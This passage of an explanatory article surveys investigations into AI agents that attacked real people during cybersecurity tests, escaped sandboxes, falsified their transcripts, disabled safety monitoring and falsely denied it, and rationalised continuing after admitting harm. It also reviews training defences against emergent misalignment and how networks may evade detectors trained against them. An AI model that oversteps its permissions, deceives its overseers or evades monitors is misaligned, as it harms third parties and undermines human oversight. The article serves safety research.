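Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. The internal research model responded more to signs that it might be harming someone. Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because it had already begun. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The three models therefore did similar things for at least partly different reasons. The investigators learned this mainly by editing the record, without having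 to trace any circuits.

The 5.5% figure shows how much can remain uncertain even after such experiments. In the original run, the research model backed down when it recognised a real company. Suppose that every further stretch of ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of doing so. The probability that it would stop within 200 actions would then be

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 68%

But if the model's choices were strongly correlated, a run that did not stop at the first opportunity might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

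### What the internal evidence added

The investigators also checked whether the models' internal activity contradicted their written reasoning. They used a natural language autoencoder to describe Mythos 5's activations at 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these actions (19%), the descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text expressed doubt.

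A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, representations of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in comparable text.

Results from two different tools are consistent with the model having doubts it did not express. But the difference is small, and the 19% would be more informative with a baseline, such as how often the descriptions call a simulated environment real. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing explanations against explicit alternatives for this reason. Anthropic itself treats the evidence as weak and inconclusive.

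The investigators then asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing harm. In 4% of the 2,430 answers that denied harm and called the environment simulated, the descriptions repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". That phrase may only summarise the text, because the model was then writing an argument for continuing.

A similar signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on anyway. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is useful if there were many such answers, but at the same rate, a set of 20 would be expected to contain only about one with the signal.

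These readings also do not show what caused the attacks. Wang and colleagues had shown that the toxic persona feature mattered by adding and subtracting it. Describing an activation involves no such test, and the doubts in the description may have had no effect on what the model did. Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than the internal readings, mainly because researchers have more experience with those two sources. That preference is awkward here because the written reasoning was itself in question.

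Anthropic also looked for a cause in Mythos 5's training but identified no single root cause. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of reinforcement learning episodes. The most common form was arguing that a rule could be ignored because the tests would not check it. Biased reasoning did not become more frequent during training, so training did not obviously reward it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated, which was true in training. That may have encouraged it to make the same excuse on the real internet.

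Developers can make a behaviour less severe before anyone has explained it. In this case, more varied exercises in respecting limits reduced the problem. The company compared the finished Mythos 5 with another version that had started from the same point midway through training and then received these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the average score for biased reasoning was 4.1 for the finished model and 2.8 for the other version.

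### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came to light in July 2026. AISI had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice, so this was not a repeat of the earlier misconfiguration.

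In August, the institute still did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

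Telling the model the truth did not make it attack less often, so a mistaken belief is probably not enough to explain its behaviour in these simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models. The September assessment only partly supports this conclusion. In that assessment, weaker signs that the target was real did not clearly deter Mythos 5, but telling it so outright mostly did. Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments count against mistaken belief as the explanation, but they do not identify what inside the network connects an admission of harm with a decision to continue.

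Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Behaviour in a test cannot easily settle this, because both would produce the same good results. One way to investigate would be to subtract a direction for test awareness, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5.

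### Cases at OpenAI

In another incident that July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. OpenAI told the investigators that the main model was no longer available to query.

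The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because the agents had researched how to alter them and METR found successful, small-scale falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had tried to read it. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the incident as evidence that interpretability has failed. But, as Henry partly concedes, it does not show that reading the model would have worked. Anthropic got only weak hints when it tried to read its own models.

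On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two further cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic observed something close to over-persistence in Mythos 5, which kept going once it had started. But persistence does not obviously explain a false denial. A company may not know why a model acted as it did, even if the company controlled the training, recorded the model's actions and has access to every weight.

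### Anthropic changes direction

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team would focus on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

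The incidents were one reason for the change, because investigators increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, so people who read only the text may miss more of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

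Anthropic now bases some of its model monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, is more critical. It argues that natural language autoencoders provide neither real understanding nor dependable control, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the tool may invent the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to detect.

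This criticism is stronger against using the tools for explanation than for detection. If a description wrongly suggests that a model is hiding something, a person can spend some time checking the record and find nothing. The tool may still be worth using if it also catches problems that don't appear in the written reasoning. But when investigators want to know why Mythos 5 attacked a particular system, they have only a few descriptions of that event, and one invented sentence could lead them to the wrong cause.

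## Can knowing the cause help training prevent misbehaviour?

Developers can sometimes reduce misbehaviour without knowing its cause, as Anthropic's extra training for one version of Mythos 5 showed. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether knowing the cause helps, because researchers have found internal model features and directions that produce it.

A developer who knows such a direction can subtract it every time the model runs, but by then the model has already learned the fault. Several groups have instead tried to prevent this by using the direction during fine-tuning.

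### Removing a direction

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The developer chooses directions that stand for unwanted concepts and removes them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. If v is a direction of length one, each activation vector h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v)v

In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product h · v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the method subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). If training pushed h five units along v, to (5, 5), the result would still be (0.8, −0.6). Because moving h along v doesn't change the result, the gradient in that direction is zero. The model should therefore not have learned to rely on v by the time the developer stops removing it after fine-tuning.

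How well this works depends on how closely v matches the concept's direction. If the concept lies along (1, 0), 53 degrees away from v, removing v leaves 80% of the concept's strength, and training can strengthen any weights that use the remainder.

*Concept ablation* made emergent misalignment about ten times rarer in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Each model needed its own sparse autoencoder and a person to interpret the features. Nadaf's persona-subspace experiment applied the same operation to several directions at once, and the model also failed to learn the narrow task.

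### Penalising chosen features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) add a penalty to the loss and leave the activations alone. They first fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it was broadly misaligned. Using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, they found the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. They then steered both models with each of these features and kept 20 that made the original model worse when pushed one way and the misaligned copy better when pushed the other way.

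Next they fine-tuned the original model again, with this loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (harmful change in feature k)²

The harmful change is any rise above the original model's activation for a feature that had risen in the misaligned copy, and any drop below it for a feature that had fallen. For example, if a feature that had risen has an activation of 1.0 in the original model, it adds 0.25 to the sum when its activation in the model being trained is 1.5, and nothing when it is 0.8.

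Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. A penalty weight (λ) of 1,000 reduced this to 21% with hardly any incoherent answers. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the one with the penalty largely avoided this incoherence.

Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment on new data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this by fine-tuning on six sets of bad examples, including legal advice and insecure code. At a suitable penalty strength λ, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. A larger set of 42 features apparently did better than the original 20, though the paper's figures for it are inconsistent.

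The narrow task here is to give bad advice, so a method that made the model harmless would fail. This makes the task a strict test of precision, but it provides little evidence about whether the method weakens ordinary abilities such as mathematics. Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected features by their effect on behaviour, so they didn't have to work out what any of them meant.

All these results come from a single pass through the 5,900 training examples, and the protection did not last with longer training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for two passes with a λ of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, although the penalty stayed close to zero throughout. The misbehaviour had returned through another mechanism while the 20 features stayed largely inactive.

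To locate that route, they replaced the retrained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, one generated token at a time. Misalignment fell to zero, so the cause had to be at that layer or earlier. A new search there found other features that could still steer the model, about 60% as strongly as the first set. Penalising both sets kept misalignment consistently lower, but this approach requires a new search after each failure.

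### Supplying the fault from outside

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried to prevent unwanted traits by adding them during training. They start with a persona vector, which is the model's average activation when it follows an instruction to show a trait, such as being evil, minus its average activation when it follows an instruction to be helpful. Their method, preventative steering, adds this vector to the activations at one layer during fine-tuning.

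According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector during training means the model doesn't need to shift in that direction itself. Suppose bad advice is easiest to predict when the activation along the evil direction is 5, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produce the 5. If the developer adds the 5 instead, the weights can stay as they are, and the activation returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector.

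*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning the model on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average and made answers more coherent. But on every dataset except code, the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. In tests on two harmless tasks, the model learned an altered form of arithmetic normally and answered questions in Faroese better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

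Adding the evil vector during reinforcement learning stopped a smaller model from learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the vector added at the strength used in the other tests, accuracy fell to 38%, and at a lower strength it stayed at 66%. In reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, and the vector probably spoils those attempts. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, since reinforcement learning is where they are most likely to be rewarded for cheating.

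### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea without access to the network's internals. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests the bad behaviour, and leaves it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with maths answers in capitalised Spanish. A GPT-4.1 model trained on these answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

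Tan and colleagues then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. This almost completely prevented emergent misalignment on all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviours. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training pushes the model less strongly to change in general. This agrees with the persona account, in which a reply the user requested is weak evidence of a bad character.

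Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the coding agent's habit in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that all hard-coded the expected value, and told it during training to write code that passes only the given test. With two of the four wordings they tried for this instruction, the model did better after training than before, even though all the examples showed cheating.

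A developer can choose a wording by checking, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the behaviour. In most of the tests, wordings that brought it out more strongly tended to work better. But small changes in wording can have a large effect. In a test on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

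### Mixing in ordinary data

A developer can also dilute the bad examples with good ones. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% of harmless instructions and answers, either at random or chosen by a score:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model

The score also has a small constant in its denominator, omitted here, to keep very low losses from distorting it. If the misaligned models have an average loss of 1.5 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1.0, the answer scores 0.5. A bad character would be unlikely to give high-scoring answers, so training on them should make adopting such a character a poor way to reduce the loss. Many of the top answers were refusals, which the researchers filtered out because they made the model less coherent.

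Their results on medical advice, together with the separate mathematics test, show how the methods differ:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad medical advice learned | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Random ordinary data | 4.4% | 52.0% | 91.3% |
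| Selected ordinary data | 1.5% | 52.4% | Not tested |

Kaczér and colleagues consider selected data the best method overall. It reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average across the four datasets without weakening the narrow behaviour. Inoculation did poorly on this model but worked better on one with 32 billion parameters. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

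Ustaomeroglu and Qu reached a different conclusion. In their tests, BLOCK-EM balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering or inoculation did. But they did not compare it with mixed-in data, and Kaczér and colleagues did not test BLOCK-EM, so the best method that uses internal features has not been tested against the best method that uses only data.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping fine-tuning early, which is simpler still and needs no special engineering for each model. Misalignment returned in BLOCK-EM's second pass, which is another reason not to train for longer than necessary.

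### When the right prompt brings it back

A model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in situations that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers to the same questions as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned.

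Another experiment trained a model on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

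Inoculation has the same weakness. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but notes that restoring or paraphrasing the training instruction can bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts much less similar to the instruction can do so too. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they trained models to take on Hitler's persona and inoculated them with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could then bring out the persona.

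The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one test, GPT-4.1 was inoculated while it learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The original instruction later made 11.6% of its answers misaligned if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering or BLOCK-EM for this weakness. Either method may share it, since a penalty based on one set of training texts may not cover an unusual prompt.

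### What does internal access add?

If a developer can describe the bad behaviour, it usually makes sense to start with an instruction or some well-chosen data. These methods need few resources, work without access to the weights, and in the tests so far do about as well as most methods based on internal features. Knowing a model's internals is more useful when the developer can't predict what will trigger the behaviour.

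*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's activations just before it responds to various prompts with its activations under the original inoculation instruction. The closer the activations are, the more strongly a prompt brings back the suppressed behaviour. Activation similarity predicts this effect better than text similarity does, and a developer could use it to decide which harmless-looking prompts to test.

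Internal measurements might also give an early warning during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites work by Fierro and Roger, who compared changes in a model's weights with a known misalignment direction. This let them detect emergent misalignment without testing the model's answers, but only in models with about 7 billion parameters.

Finally, a developer may sense that something is wrong without being able to describe it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes an update to ChatGPT that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was "off", but the company released it anyway and learned of the problem from users. Goodfire hopes that tools for comparing a model's internals before and after training could show developers what is wrong in such cases. This is plausible, but the essay reports no test of it.

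### Training against a detector

All of these defences start from misbehaviour that someone has already noticed. BLOCK-EM needs a misaligned copy of the model, a persona vector needs a named trait, and an inoculation prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. None of them could have prevented the first case of emergent misalignment, because nobody knew to look for it. They can prevent a known fault from recurring on new data, as the features from financial advice did. A general "evil" direction may also cover some faults that nobody has seen, but it would be less likely to cover a well-meaning agent that persists too long.

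A more general objection applies to any training that uses an internal detector. A network can lower the detector's penalty either by stopping the behaviour or by representing it in a way that the detector misses. If the behaviour helps with the rest of the loss, gradient descent may favour the second option, leaving the developer with the same misbehaviour and a detector that no longer works. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name already common among AI safety researchers.

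BLOCK-EM's second pass is a mild example. A developer who watched only the 20 penalised features would have concluded that the model was safe, even though about a third of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. But a new search of the same layer found the replacement features, so the misbehaviour was still detectable.

Many researchers would rather keep interpretability out of training so that they can use it as an independent check on the finished model. Neel Nanda describes this hope in the forum post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, but thinks it is too early to rule out using interpretability in training. He argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and that experiments are needed to find out whether internal measures are more dangerous. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve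 as the check.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to the straightforward version of such training for language models, but supports research into other versions. It argues that human brains seem to base some of their rewards on internal beliefs, since people respond emotionally to the mere belief that a distant friend is suffering.

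### Goodfire's reply

Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath agrees that crude versions fail. If the training data requires a concept, blocking one direction that represents it will only make the network represent it another way. His principle is "not fighting backprop", which means leaving the network an acceptable way to fit the data.

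Nanda makes the same point about concept ablation, which he says "seems to somewhat work". A model can fit examples of insecure code by becoming bad in general or by learning only to write insecure code. If the narrow solution is available, an intervention only has to make the general one harder to reach than the narrow one, not withstand unlimited pressure. BLOCK-EM's results fit this description for one pass through the data, but the second pass suggests that the effect can wear off.

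Goodfire's main test concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT to detect claims that were likely false and to assess attempts at correcting them. They then used the probes' outputs as rewards in reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so that the trained model could not earn a reward just by changing its own activations.

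The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations and did as well as before on standard benchmarks. But only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from improvements in what the model wrote after a correction was inserted into its text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit depends on running the monitor whenever someone uses the model, so the preventive effect of training itself was modest.

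The hallucination experiment is more informative about the objection. McGrath reports that the probes still detected hallucinations in the trained model's own activations after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, so training on an internal detector did not destroy it in this case. However, training may create little pressure to hide honest mistakes from the detector. It would create more pressure to hide cheating that earns a high reward, which the experiment did not test.

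McGrath also suggests using different tools for training and for checking. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a developer who checks a model once before release can use slower and more thorough ones. He concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, in which case training that makes one tool fail could make the others fail too. Nanda proposes experiments that would help to settle this. One would train a model against a fixed probe, then test whether a newly trained probe, or a completely different tool, can still find the behaviour.
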